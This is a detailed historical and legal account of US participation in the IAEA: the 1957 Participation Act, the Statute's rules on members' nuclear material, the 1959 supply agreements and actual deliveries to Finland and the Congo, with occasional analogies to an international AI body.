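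Strauss overstated how freely the United States could leave the agency. Article XVIII of the IAEA Statute allows a member to withdraw at will only after the first five years. Before that, it can leave only if it is unwilling to accept an amendment. Under the same article, an amendment takes effect for all members once two-thirds of them have accepted it, so a member that disagreed could leave but could not stay under the old terms. It was therefore wrong, or at least misleading, to tell senators that an amendment could bind the United States only if it ratified.

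The next day Eisenhower met Republican senators Bourke Hickenlooper and William Knowland, the party's Senate leader, for about 40 minutes. No record of what they said has turned up in the Eisenhower Library or the State Department files. Eisenhower could not lose the support of many senators. With all 96 present he needed 64 votes, and his party held 47 seats, according to figures in ProQuest.

The opponents won one concession. According to Time's *Foreign-Aid Victory*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved membership, over the State Department's protests, on the single condition that the United States withdraw if the agency adopted an amendment the Senate disapproved. This was a sensible request because, under Article XVIII, other governments could change the text to which senators were consenting.

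The Senate consented on 18 June 1957, with an understanding to this effect. Eisenhower signed the ratification on 29 July. In *Remarks at Ceremony Following Ratification of the Statute*, delivered at the White House, he quoted his secretary of state's hope that splitting the atom might lead to the unifying of a divided world.

### The Participation Act

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Appointment of United States representatives in International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), a report on the Senate version of the bill, is dated 31 July, two days after the ratification. Congress gave the bill final approval on 20 August, and Eisenhower signed it on 28 August. Most of the Act concerns how the United States conducts itself as a member of the agency.

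The president appoints the American representative and a deputy with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them at will. Under section 4 of the Act, they must follow the president's instructions at all times and cast every vote as he directs, including votes on the agency's board. The Act gives Congress no power to instruct them.

Congress instead required the executive branch to keep it informed. Section 3 requires the president to report at least once a year on the agency's activities and American participation in them. The State Department and the AEC also had to keep three congressional committees "currently informed". Section 5 authorises whatever sums are necessary for the American share of the agency's expenses. Congress still had to vote the money each year, but it set no ceiling. It controlled uranium much more strictly than funding.

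The rules on uranium are in section 7, which the US Congress wrote as an amendment to section 54 of the 1954 Act. It added four:

- The AEC must charge at least its published domestic price for material it distributes abroad, unless a later law provides otherwise.
- It may give material away to support peaceful research or for medical therapy, but only up to $10,000 worth a year to one nation or $50,000 worth to a group of nations.
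- It may supply the agency, or any group of nations, only with the amounts and for the periods that Congress has authorised.
- It may, subject to section 123, distribute to the agency 5,000 kilograms of contained uranium-235, plus special nuclear material equal to everything that all other members make available up to 1 July 1960.

The amendment thus allowed the AEC to supply an international agency, which the 1954 text had not clearly allowed, but it also limited how much the AEC could supply. For transfers to a single nation, the Act set no limit on quantity, and the amount depended on the president's annual determination and the section 123 agreement. For the agency, Congress insisted on setting the amount itself. Senators had worried about whom the agency might supply, and a fixed quantity limited the damage if they were right.

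Congress authorised the AEC to distribute a first amount of up to 5,000 kilograms but did not order it to, so the promise to the agency depended on Eisenhower's word until the two sides signed an agreement. Congress also reserved the right to set time limits on deliveries, but it set none for this first amount. The 1960 date determined only which contributions from other members counted towards the match.

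The matching provision was a more unusual grant of power, because Congress approved a formula and the amount depended on what other governments contributed. In theory there was no upper limit. If the Soviet Union had offered 10,000 kilograms, the AEC would have been authorised to supply another 10,000. The risk was small in practice, because a rival could raise the American contribution only by giving up an equal amount of its own material. Such a formula suits a supplier that is well ahead of others and wants them to contribute. The Soviet and British agreements of May 1959 totalled only 70 kilograms. Eisenhower had offered in 1956 to match contributions made "on comparable terms", but Congress left that condition out, so under the Act's wording even material offered at a high price would count.

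The Participation Act as Congress passed it in 1957 gives the date as 1 July 1960, which Eisenhower had announced. Section 54 in the current U.S. Code gives 1 June 1960, although the Code's own note on the 1957 amendment gives July. June looks like an error introduced later. It has had no noticeable practical effect, since the period ended long ago, but the 1957 text is the one to cite for what Congress authorised at the time.

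Section 6 protects federal employees who go to work for the agency. Section 8 carries out the Senate's understanding on amendments. If the agency's members adopt an amendment, and the Senate refuses its consent by a formal vote and notifies the president, all further authority under sections 2 to 5 ends. This authority continues if the Senate merely fails to act. Once it ends, the president can no longer appoint representatives, instruct them or pay the American share of expenses, except as needed to settle existing obligations and wind up participation.

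Congress did not include section 7 in that list, so by the wording of section 8 the permission to supply uranium, which is in the Atomic Energy Act, would survive the end of American participation. This made the authority to supply the agency separate from the authority to take part in it. The omission may have been an oversight, or the drafters may have thought it harmless because a president who had just taken the country out of the agency was unlikely to send it fuel.

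### What the treaty did and what the Acts did

From 29 July 1957, when it ratified the IAEA Statute, until 28 August, when the Participation Act was signed, the United States was bound by the Statute but had no law that specifically allowed it to supply the agency. The treaty by itself made the United States a member, with a vote and a share of the costs, and triggered sections 121 and 122. It did not oblige the United States to supply any nuclear material, so it gave the AEC no ground for setting aside the ban in section 57. Even on the most generous reading of section 124, the AEC would have needed a section 123 agreement, which had to be before the Joint Committee for 30 days.

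Congress could not have made the United States a member by passing the Participation Act alone, because membership came from ratifying the Statute. But it could probably have authorised the supply without membership, because Section 7 names the agency as a recipient and does not require the United States to belong to it. A legislature could likewise separate joining an AI body from contributing assets to it, so that a country could do either without the other.

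By September 1957 the government owned the uranium, the AEC had permission to distribute it, and the treaty was in force. But the United States still could not transfer the material because it had no section 123 agreement with the agency. They signed one on 11 May 1959, more than 20 months after Congress had authorised the 5,000 kilograms.

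## What the IAEA Statute says about material supplied by members

The May 1959 agreement applied terms that the IAEA Statute had already set for any member willing to supply nuclear material. Most of these terms are in Article IX, which has not changed since governments signed it in 1956. A member is almost entirely free to decide whether to pledge material and how much, but has much less say over what happens to it afterwards.

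### What a member takes on by joining

In April 1956 Wadsworth had just led the American side in the twelve-nation talks that produced the main draft of the Statute. In *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting* (Wadsworth, 1956), he told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the only specific commitment he saw in joining the agency was to pay a share of its administrative budget. Governments would not be promising to supply fissionable material, take part in an atomic pool, put their bilateral agreements under the agency or accept inspection. Fischer likewise calls the budget payment the sole legal obligation of joining.

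Bechhoefer and Stein also note that members loosely undertake to share information they consider helpful, and the Statute contains a few other minor duties. None of these duties requires a member to supply uranium, and the substantial duties all depend on a further step by the member.

| Duty | When it arises |
|---|---|
| Pay a share of the administrative budget | On joining |
| Notify the agency of any material the member is prepared to supply | On joining |
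| Respect the independence of the agency's staff | On joining |
| Deliver material without delay when the agency asks | After the member has made the material available on agreed terms |
| Renounce military use of the agency's help and accept inspection | On signing an agreement for an agency project |
| Accept inspection of other nuclear activities | When the member asks for it, alone or with a trading partner |

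The United States used this freedom as leverage. Wadsworth reported that the Indian delegate had openly challenged the United States to say how much it would contribute. Wadsworth had declined to answer, because India was still resisting parts of the safeguards and leaving the amount open preserved American bargaining power. He recommended announcing a substantial first amount when the conference on the Statute opened that September. Eisenhower offered 5,000 kilograms on the closing day, after the delegates had settled the safeguards articles.

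### From pledge to delivery

Article IX sets out a procedure with six steps:

1. The member decides how much special fissionable material to offer and agrees the terms with the agency.
2. It notifies the agency of the quantity, form and composition of what it is prepared to make available "in conformity with its laws".
3. It keeps the material in its own stores or, if the agency agrees, puts it in an agency depot.
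4. When a project needs material, the agency tells the member how much to deliver, to whom, where and by what method.
5. The member delivers without delay.
6. The agency verifies the quantity and reports it to the members periodically.

Domestic law applies at the second step, so a legislature can limit what its government pledges, as Congress did in the Participation Act. The duty to deliver has no exception for domestic law. A government whose law required a new licence for every shipment could therefore owe the agency a delivery it was not yet allowed to make, unless it had made its pledge conditional on the licence.

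A member may at any time change the quantity, form or composition of the material it has pledged, but only with the approval of the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body.

By default a pledge lasted one calendar year, and members were to give notice of the next year's material by 1 November. Bechhoefer and Stein thought the chief suppliers would not have bound themselves for longer before seeing how well the agency worked. But they called the rule somewhat unrealistic, because a reactor needs fuel throughout its life and American bilateral agreements generally promised at least five years' supply. The Board could set a different period, and the United States made its offer on the assumption that it would.

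The agency may decide how much natural uranium to accept, but it has no right to refuse special fissionable material. A South African delegate explained at the conference that a right of refusal would conflict with the aim of drawing material out of weapons stockpiles. In practice the agency could probably turn down an offer, because it had to agree on the price.

### Who decides where the material goes

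Once a member has made material available, the Board decides how it is used. Under paragraph J of Article IX, a donor has no right to insist that the agency keep its material separate or to choose the project that receives it. The rule covers uranium held in the donor's own stores as well as in a depot. Bechhoefer and Stein think its purpose was to make all contributed material available for every approved project.

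This casts doubt on Strauss's assurance that the United States could keep its contributions from going to Soviet satellite states. The Statute gave it no right to do that, though a determined donor had some ways around the rule.

The simplest way for a donor to control where its material went was to pledge little to the agency and supply friendly countries directly. A donor could also ask the agency to agree to a particular use. Bechhoefer and Stein point out that paragraph J gives members no right to demand a particular use, but does not forbid the agency from agreeing to one. They leave open how far such an agreement would bind the agency, and whether a donor could rule out a region or a type of project.

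Article XI also lets a donor that keeps its uranium at home negotiate with each recipient, even though it has already promised to deliver. When a member supplies a project directly, the project agreement must include the terms that the recipient has arranged with that supplier. The Statute has no provision for cases where the two cannot agree.

The Statute also leaves open who owns the material. Article XIII uses the word "reimbursement" and Article XII uses "return", and both words could fit either a sale or a lease. Bechhoefer and Stein praise the omission because it let the Board fit each transaction to national law. American bilateral agreements already used both forms, with leases for research reactors and sales for power reactors. They thought the legal form mattered little as long as safeguards worked. That is reasonable from the agency's side, but the form matters more to a donor.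 An owner that leases out fuel can claim it back when the lease ends, while a seller has to rely on the agency to find a violation and call for the fuel's return.

### Bank or clearing house

The agency must protect any material in its possession against weather, theft, sabotage and forcible seizure. It must also spread its stocks so that large amounts of special fissionable material do not build up in any one country or region. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had also relied on geographic dispersal, but the Statute requires it only for material the agency itself holds, so the rule would allow the United States to keep all its pledged material on American soil.

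Bechhoefer and Stein expected the agency to struggle to find storage sites. They wanted places where guards could get rid of the material at short notice if someone tried to seize it, and suggested an island, where the guards could dump it into the sea. They thought Vienna unsuitable for a depot. But according to Fischer, the expectation that the agency would store large amounts of fissile material was one argument for putting its headquarters in Vienna, on neutral ground between the two blocs.

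Negotiators had disagreed since 1954 about whether the agency should hold material at all. It could be a "bank" that took custody of what members contributed, or a "clearing house" that only matched requests with suppliers and arranged deliveries. The US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) traces the bank idea to Eisenhower's speech and to an American outline of 19 March 1954, which put receiving and storing atomic materials first among the agency's functions. The Soviet Union replied in April that the contributions would be too small to reduce weapons programmes, and that power reactors would meanwhile produce more weapons material.

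On 5 November 1954 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that a clearing house might be preferable given the Soviet rejection. Fischer explains that without Soviet material there was no point in placing American and British stocks under the agency's physical control. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, objected that a clearing house might claim the power to block transfers between states. Lodge answered that any state would remain free to supply another without the agency's consent. The agency would thus compete with its own members instead of holding the monopoly that the Baruch Plan had proposed for an international body.

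In July 1955 the Soviet Union joined the negotiations and offered its 50 kilograms, and the United States partly returned to the idea of a bank. The Soviet delegation was still wary. Wadsworth reports that its first amendments in 1956 would have let the agency store only token quantities, though it later accepted wording that left room for a pool. He described this as a voluntary pool that would exist only if the nuclear powers later agreed among themselves to deliver material for storage.

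Bechhoefer and Stein read the final text as allowing the agency to be both a bank and a clearing house. Article IX requires the agency to acquire storage facilities as soon as practicable, so in their view it clearly authorises a bank and even implies that there will be one. Article III lets the agency act as an intermediary between members, as a clearing house does. They add that the agency is a bank only for material that a supplier has chosen to store with it, because everything else goes straight from supplier to recipient.

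Their reading fits the text, but it makes the bank depend on the donors. The agency can require members to deliver material to it only when this is "really necessary" for operations and research in its own facilities, so it cannot build up a reserve by demanding deliveries. The negotiators added "really" at Soviet insistence.

In the event, the agency did not turn into a nuclear bank and did little work as a clearing house. Many members of Congress in the late 1950s preferred bilateral supply, which let them control who received American material, and Fischer counts this among the main reasons. The low-enriched uranium bank that the agency now owns came decades later.

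### From request to project

A member that wants help with a project applies under Article XI, explaining the project's purpose and extent. The agency may send experts to examine it. Before approving the project, the Board must consider whether it is useful and feasible, whether the plans, money, staff and safety standards are adequate, and whether resources are being shared fairly. It must also consider the special needs of "under-developed areas" and whether the applicant is unable to get what it needs by itself. This last consideration suggests that the drafters had in mind states with few other sources.

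The agency and the recipient then sign a project agreement that allocates the material, arranges its transfer, sets the charges, and covers patents and disputes. The recipient promises not to use the help to further any military purpose and accepts safeguards. The agency may help the recipient find outside finance but does not have to guarantee a loan.

The Statute does not define "military purpose". France proposed limiting the term to nuclear explosions and the use of radioactive poisons, but never pressed the proposal to a vote. That definition would have allowed a recipient to fuel a submarine. India's delegate pointed out that uranium supplied for a civilian reactor frees a state's own uranium for bombs, and suggested that states with military programmes should get no help at all. Inspectors can confirm that the supplied fuel stayed in the reactor and still miss this effect. The same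 problem arises with any input that is easy to substitute, including computing time.

Under Article XII the agency can examine reactor designs, require records and reports, and approve the method of reprocessing (chemically separating plutonium from used fuel). Its inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need to account for the material. The host state may send escorts, provided they do not delay the inspectors. Bechhoefer and Stein call these powers unprecedented, although American inspectors had much the same rights under bilateral agreements.

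Safeguards took up about half of the debates at the conference, and the sharpest dispute was over plutonium. The draft gave the agency broad control over what recipients did with the plutonium their reactors produced. According to Fischer, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha objected that "23 gentlemen in Vienna" would dominate any state that accepted help. Under the compromise, a state keeps what it needs, under safeguards, for research or for reactors that it already has or is building. It deposits the surplus with the agency, which must return it promptly when the state needs it for the same uses. The agency's depots could therefore fill with plutonium from recipients even if suppliers never deposited any material.

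If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to correct the violation at once and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state still fails to act within a reasonable time, the Board can cut or suspend assistance and call for the return of material and equipment. The General Conference, the assembly of all members, can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

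Bechhoefer and Stein do not think a state could delay these measures by starting a legal dispute. But they concede that recovering misused material would depend on the state's cooperation. Any enforcement by the Security Council would be subject to the veto. The agency's most dependable sanction was to stop the next delivery, which worked only against a state that still needed one.

### Payment, services and equipment

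Article XIII requires the Board to agree on reimbursement with any member that supplies materials, services, equipment or facilities, unless the two sides decide otherwise. Article XIV keeps the money for this separate from the agency's running costs. All members share the administrative budget, which includes the cost of safeguards on agency projects, on a scale modelled on UN dues. Charges paid by recipients go into a separate fund used to pay suppliers.

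Bechhoefer and Stein saw that the charges could drive customers away if states could buy the same fuel more cheaply under a bilateral agreement. They suggested that suppliers could sell to the agency below cost as an indirect subsidy, since the Statute does not require uniform prices. Four months later Congress set a minimum price in the Participation Act, which left the AEC little room to do this. According to Fischer, much of the Statute's financial machinery was never used.

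In a single sentence, Article X allows members to make services, equipment and facilities available to the agency where they would help it do its work. It does not require yearly notice or delivery without delay, and it has no rule on storage. Paragraph J of Article IX prevents a member supplying uranium from choosing who uses it, but the paragraph covers only materials supplied under that article, so a member lending a laboratory could apparently insist on choosing its users. All other terms have to be set in the individual agreement. Computing time is closer to a service than to a stock of material, so for that asset AI drafters will find in the Statute a permission to contribute but very few terms.

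### Contributions and seats on the Board

Donors let the Board choose the projects, so they cared who sat on it. Under the American outline of 1954, the principal contributors were expected to have seats and possibly special voting privileges on matters such as allocating fissionable material. At one stage the negotiators considered weighting votes by contribution, as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund do. Bechhoefer and Stein say the negotiators dropped the idea largely because contributions of different types of material were technically difficult to value. Members of the two financial bodies contribute money, but there was no obvious rate of exchange between enriched uranium and ore. The negotiators also rejected permanent seats for the leading atomic powers because they could not find criteria that would last.

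The first multilateral draft, of August 1955, still reserved five of 16 seats for the most important contributors of fissionable material and technical assistance. Five more went to states chosen from the main producers and contributors of uranium and other raw materials. In the treaty as signed, which the UK Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1958) reproduces, the Board had 23 members:

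- the five states most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of raw materials
- the most advanced state in each of the five world regions that the leading five did not cover
- two of Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, as producers of raw materials
- one supplier of technical assistance
- ten states elected by the General Conference

A state no longer had to contribute to hold one of the technology seats. At the conference, Denmark and Iran proposed an amendment to restore this requirement, and the Danish delegate argued that a state unwilling to contribute should not sit on the Board as an advanced power. South Africa's delegate replied that it would be hard to value contributions or even decide what counted as one, and Denmark and Iran withdrew the amendment. The United States could therefore have kept its seat without contributing anything, and when it did pledge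 nearly all the enriched uranium, it still had one vote out of 23.

Wadsworth told Dulles that the delegation had accepted this change "reluctantly". But he had also counted votes and expected at least 13 of the 23 members to side with the United States on important questions. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so support from friendly governments could replace weighted votes. That protection depended on the Board's membership, which later amendments changed. Under the current Statute, the General Conference elects 22 of the Board's 35 members.

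### Leaving with obligations outstanding

Article XVIII restricted members from leaving at will until July 1962. Leaving does not release a member from contracts made under Article XI or from its budget share for that year. A recipient that withdraws therefore remains bound by its promise against military use, and a supplier that has contracted to fuel a particular reactor would probably have to keep supplying it.

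Article XVIII does not mention material that a member has pledged but the agency has not yet assigned to a project. Whether the pledge still binds a member that withdraws depends on the terms that member negotiated. Bechhoefer and Stein advised supplying members to include a clause in their agreements ending their duty to furnish material if they withdrew over an amendment they could not accept.

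## The 1959 supply agreement and what was delivered under it

The IAEA arranged its first supply of nuclear fuel before it had a standing agreement with any supplier. Japan wanted three tons of natural uranium for a research reactor, the agency invited tenders, and Canada supplied the metal free of charge. The contracts date from 24 March 1959, according to the IAEA's *Information Circulars*. In its own account, the IAEA describes the procedure as "rather ad hoc" and explains that it needed general terms in place before the next request. The three agreements of 11 May 1959 set those terms for enriched uranium.

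### The American terms

The American agreement, which the IAEA published with the other two, has six articles. Article II contains most of the supply terms, which closely follow the limits Congress had set in the Participation Act.

The United States promised the 5,000 kilograms and the matching amount that Congress had authorised. The matching amount was 70 kilograms, which brought the total from all three suppliers to 5,140. Sterling Cole, the agency's director general, seems to have included it when he said at the signing that the agency could draw on more than 5,100 kilograms. Any further US supply depended on what "may be authorized by the United States", which left the decision with Congress.

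The uranium could be enriched up to 20 percent. The two sides could agree on a higher level for research reactors, materials-testing reactors, and research generally.

The United States kept the material until the agency requested it, and would then deliver it to the agency or to a member the agency named. The agency did not have to order anything, so in commercial terms the pledge was an option to buy.

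The two sides still had to agree on the payment, form, composition and delivery schedule for each order. In practice the AEC signed a separate contract for every delivery. The United States could therefore hold up a delivery it disliked by refusing to sign, which gave Strauss's assurance to senators about Soviet satellite states a stronger basis than the Statute alone.

The agreement set prices at the AEC's published domestic charges at the time of supply. The Act also allowed the AEC to give the agency $50,000 worth of material a year.

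The agreement also covered the rest of the fuel cycle. If the agency wanted natural uranium or other reactor materials, the United States would help it buy them from American firms, and might supply them itself if no firm offered reasonable terms. The United States would take back used fuel for reprocessing and return the recovered material or an equivalent amount. It could also buy plutonium and other special nuclear material produced in agency projects, but only for peaceful use.

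Under Article III, the agency or the receiving state was responsible for how it used the material, and the United States did not guarantee that the material suited any particular purpose. Any lease had to free the American owner from liability after delivery.

Article V contains the guarantee against military use that section 123 required. The agency could not answer for the states that would end up with the uranium, so it gave the guarantee only "to the full extent of its statutory powers". It therefore promised to use its powers of inspection and sanction, but did not promise that these would prevent military use.

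### The Soviet and British pledges

All three governments kept their uranium in their own countries until the agency asked for it and left the details to later contracts. Their terms differed in price and duration.

| Term | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 5,000 kg plus the match | 50 kg | 20 kg |
| Enrichment | Up to 20 percent; higher by agreement for research and test reactors | Up to 20 percent, as the agency wishes | Up to 20 percent; same exception as the American agreement |
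| Price | AEC's domestic charges at the time | Based on the lowest international prices at delivery | At least as good as for any other foreign customer |
| Liability after delivery | Agency or receiving state responsible for use | None for the Soviet government | None for Britain; cover against third-party claims must be arranged first |
| Duration | 20 years | Until a year after either side ends it | Until the end of any year after 1960 in which Britain gives notice |

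The United States, the largest supplier, made the longest commitment. The Soviet Union could leave with a year's notice, and Britain could withdraw at the end of any calendar year from 1961 on. The Soviet price clause was generous on paper because it matched the lowest price among the suppliers. The Soviet government also said it was willing to supply more later, on terms to be negotiated.

### What the pledge was worth

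In 1957 the White House valued 100,000 kilograms of uranium-235 at about $1.7 billion, or $17,000 a kilogram (*Statement by the President Announcing Determination Making Additional Uranium 235 Available*, American Presidency Project). At this rate, the 5,000 kilograms pledged to the agency were worth about $85 million, and the $50,000 gift limit covered just under 3 kilograms. Half of the 100,000 kilograms was for use abroad, so the pledge equaled a tenth of the foreign share.

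Actual prices varied with enrichment. The IAEA's *The Texts of the Instruments Connected with the Agency's Assistance to Finland* (1961) includes a price list, attached to a 1960 contract with Finland, that gives the AEC's charges per gram of uranium. The last column below shows each charge divided by the share of uranium-235.

| Enrichment | Price per gram of uranium | Price per gram of uranium-235 |
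|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | $2.374 | $15.83 |
| 20 percent | $3.223 | $16.12 |
| 90 percent | $15.361 | $17.07 |

On these figures, the pledge was worth about $81 million if supplied as uranium enriched to 20 percent and $85 million if enriched to 90 percent. A later contract with the Congo, published in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Instruments Connected with the Agency's Assistance* (1971), lists 20 percent enriched uranium at $2.222 a gram, 31 percent less than in 1960. At that price, the yearly gift was enough for 4.5 kilograms of uranium-235, up from 3.1.

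Buyers paid the charge in force at the time of transfer, so they gained if prices fell but carried the risk of a rise. The 1971 contract removed most of that risk. If the AEC's charges on the day of transfer exceeded the listed charges, the IAEA could cancel without owing anything, and had to cancel if the Congo asked.

### A delivery to Finland

Finland wanted a small reactor, the 100-kilowatt Triga Mark II, for training and research at its Institute of Technology at Otaniemi. It chose an American manufacturer and asked the agency for help getting the reactor and its fuel. The Board approved the project, and two agreements followed in December 1960: a supply agreement among the agency, Finland and the AEC, and a project agreement between the agency and Finland.

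The order was for about 13 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which contains 2.6 kilograms of uranium-235. A further 5 grams, enriched to more than 90 percent, went into instruments that measure the reactor's activity. The contract set out these steps:

1. The AEC released the uranium to the American manufacturer on its own terms and licence conditions.
2. The manufacturer made the fuel elements and certified how much uranium they held and how enriched it was. All three parties could check the fuel figures and had to agree on them. If they could not, any of them could ask a laboratory acceptable to all three to decide.
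3. A carrier hired by Finland took the fuel to the port of Los Angeles, after 30 days' notice to the AEC.
4. At the agency's request, the AEC handed the fuel to Finland at the port and authorised its export. Finland signed a receipt and became fully responsible for it.
5. When the fuel left American jurisdiction, title passed to the agency and then "immediately and automatically" to Finland.

| Stage | Who held title | Who had the uranium |
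|---|---|---|
| Fuel manufacture | United States | Manufacturer |
| Transport to Los Angeles | United States | Finland's carrier |
| After handover at the port | United States | Finland |
| On leaving American jurisdiction | Agency for an instant, then Finland | Finland |
| In the reactor | Finland | Finland |

The agency owned the fuel only for an instant and never took physical possession of it. Title could hardly have passed earlier, because under section 52 of the Atomic Energy Act only the US government could still own special nuclear material in the United States. Finland paid the agency, which paid the AEC the same amount, so the agency made no profit on the fuel.

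At the listed prices, the order cost about $42,000, which the AEC could have covered in full from its yearly gift. The contract required the AEC to decide whether to do so by the end of the calendar year in which the parties concluded it. Finland signed on 30 December, leaving the AEC one day to decide.

The agency owned the fuel only briefly. That was enough to make this an agency supply, but the lasting controls came from the project agreement and did not depend on the agency still owning the fuel. Finland promised not to use the reactor, its fuel or any plutonium it produced to further a military purpose, and it accepted the agency's inspection rights under the Statute. If the two sides disagreed about safeguards, the Board could order Finland to comply while arbitration was under way.

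### Uranium already in the Congo

The Congo case shows that title to uranium could change hands without the uranium being moved. In December 1958 Belgium bought American fuel for a small Triga reactor at Lovanium University in Léopoldville, now Kinshasa. When the Congo became independent in 1960, the American uranium was in a new state, but the promises about how it would be used had been made by Belgium, the former ruler.

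The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for the transfer of title to enriched uranium* (1963) records that Belgium gave the fuel to the Congo on 27 June 1962. Title passed from Belgium to the agency and immediately on to the Congo, free of charge, while the uranium stayed in the reactor and its associated facilities. The uranium weighed about 10 kilograms and contained 2 kilograms of uranium-235. The agreement took effect only in December, when the agency received proof that the Congolese representative had authority to sign, but it applied retroactively from June.

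The United States approved on the condition that the reactor and fuel come under an agency project, with agency safeguards, and that the uranium count towards the American pledge. About 2 kilograms of the 5,000 pledged were therefore counted as supplied without any material leaving an American store.

Under a second contract, for new fuel, the AEC would sell the agency up to 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 20 percent, and the agency would sell it to the Congo. Two days before the signing, the AEC's A. A. Wells sent Congress a letter about the contract, printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1962). Wells told the committee that the university had kept the reactor running undisturbed through the country's civil conflict, protected by United Nations and Congolese guards.

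According to the newspaper Dawn, the United States later met the Congo's additional fuel needs from its $50,000 gift offer for 1962. The rest of the gift went to a Pakistani research reactor at Rawalpindi.

### How much of the pledge was used

By April 1965, five states had received American nuclear materials and equipment through agency projects: Finland, Mexico, Yugoslavia, Pakistan and the Congo. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, listed them in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965). The total the agency has drawn since 1959 is uncertain, but contracts with two of the five states give an idea of the scale.

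| Contract | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Finland, 1960 | 2.6 kg |
| Congo, 1962, fuel already at the reactor | 2.0 kg |
| Congo, 1962, new fuel, as amended in 1968 | up to 0.28 kg |
| Finland, 1966 | 0.37 kg |
| Finland, later contract | 0.38 kg |
| Congo, 1971 | 2.9 kg |

The IAEA's *The Texts of the Instruments Connected with the Agency's Assistance* (1968) contains the Congo amendment, and the smaller Finnish orders are in contracts the IAEA published. The six amounts total about 8.5 kilograms, less than 0.2 percent of the 5,000 kilograms pledged. The other three states would have had to order far more than Finland and the Congo did to use even a few percent of the pledge by 1965. Later orders may have been much larger, because the agreement also allowed fuel for power reactors, which need hundreds of kilograms.

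In the mid-1960s the United States leased, rather than sold, enriched uranium for a research reactor in Uruguay under a three-party contract listed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1966). The Soviet Union also supplied at least one agency project. In a project agreement published by the IAEA, it agreed to sell Finland up to 30 kilograms of uranium enriched to 10 percent, containing 3 kilograms of uranium-235. The Soviet export organisation sold the material directly to Finland, and the agency allocated it without buying it.

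The United States supplied far more uranium directly to other countries than through the agency. By June 1962 it had transferred 328 kilograms of uranium-235 to France and 220 to West Germany, and Wells thought the figure for Canada was about 85. It had also set aside 30,000 kilograms for a joint power programme with Euratom, the atomic energy community of six western European states. One Italian power reactor in that programme was allocated about 6,000 kilograms, more than the whole pledge to the agency.

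### Why most states bought directly

Most of the bilateral agreements were older than the agency, and countries saw little reason to change a supplier relationship that worked. In 1962, when the agreements with Brazil, Greece, Israel, Portugal, Thailand and the Republic of China (Taiwan) were about to expire, the United States suggested that each country get its fuel through the agency. Each asked for an extension instead. Several said they liked the idea in principle but doubted they could finish negotiating with the agency in time. Argentina turned down the same suggestion even after the AEC urged it to reconsider.

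The agency also had no price advantage, because Congress had set the same minimum price for all uranium sent abroad. Direct buyers could get better financing. In *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1959), the National Security Council's executive secretary circulated a progress report by the AEC and the State Department. The report lists what Euratom projects could receive: fuel on deferred payment, long-term loans towards building the plant, guarantees against some fuel costs, and an assured market for their plutonium for ten years. Of these, the agreement with the agency offered only a possible purchase of plutonium. Its main advantage was that it ran for 20 years, while most of the 1962 extensions lasted two.

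Dislike of inspection probably played a part, at least at first. The same report says that several states seemed averse to accepting agency safeguards or working through the agency, and that India was leading the opposition on the Board. But inspection cannot be the whole explanation, because bilateral agreements gave American inspectors access too. By 1965 twenty countries had agreed to let the agency inspect what the United States had supplied, and most of them still bought their fuel directly.

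Israel is the clearest example of a state agreeing to accept the agency's inspectors without buying fuel through the agency. In 1964 it planned to let its bilateral agreement lapse and buy fuel through the agency. That December it asked to renew the agreement instead, but said it would accept agency inspectors. The agency thus gained a large role in checking transactions between others, while its role as a supplier stayed small.

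### The argument in Washington

American officials knew that their bilateral supply agreements competed with the agency. The 1959 report mentions a concern that bilateral supply "undercuts the role of the Agency". In 1958, AEC chairman John McCone had told the agency's General Conference that the United States would come to treat the agency as the main channel for its international programmes. Seaborg later argued that a single international inspection system would be more efficient and objective than many bilateral ones and could help prepare for wider arms control.

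The case for direct supply was that it already worked. The same 1959 report calls the bilateral agreements effective and says no major change was likely soon. In 1962 an advisory committee under Henry Smyth, the American representative to the agency, endorsed a middle course of encouraging countries to use the agency as far as practicable without forcing them, because any such arrangement needed their consent.

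Congressman Melvin Price doubted that this would work. At the 1962 hearing he asked whether other countries would always prefer to get fuel bilaterally unless the United States insisted that they go through the agency. Wells conceded that the AEC had not had "too much luck" so far. Congressman Craig Hosmer was "not sold on the IAEA proposition" and thought it unfair to push Sweden towards the agency while other countries got what they wanted directly.

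Sweden's case came closest to testing Price's point. Sweden had asked for large amounts of uranium for its planned power stations, and the AEC urged it to wait at least another year while both sides explored supply through the agency. Meanwhile, the AEC planned to raise Sweden's bilateral limit from 200 to 400 kilograms to meet more urgent needs. Wells denied discrimination and described the pressure on Sweden as "friendly persuasion".

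Price's argument was stronger. The United States charged the same for uranium whether countries bought it through the IAEA or directly, but buying directly was familiar and often came with better credit. A government that pledged computing time to an international AI body would face the same problem if its allies could still get that time directly on easier terms.

### Three amendments

The American agreement entered into force on 7 August 1959, according to a copy published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group (*Agreement between the U.S. and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1959). It was due to expire in August 1979, but the two sides have extended it twice.

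The first amendment took effect on 31 May 1974 and extended the agreement's term from 20 to 55 years. It also removed three of the original promises: the AEC's domestic price, the yearly gift, and the return of used fuel for reprocessing. The two sides still had to settle the payment for each delivery, but the agreement no longer specified how to do so.

The second amendment took effect on 6 May 1980, according to the IAEA. It probably added the annex on physical protection (guards, barriers and other measures against theft and sabotage), because the 2014 amendment revises such an annex and neither the 1959 text nor the 1974 amendment contains one.

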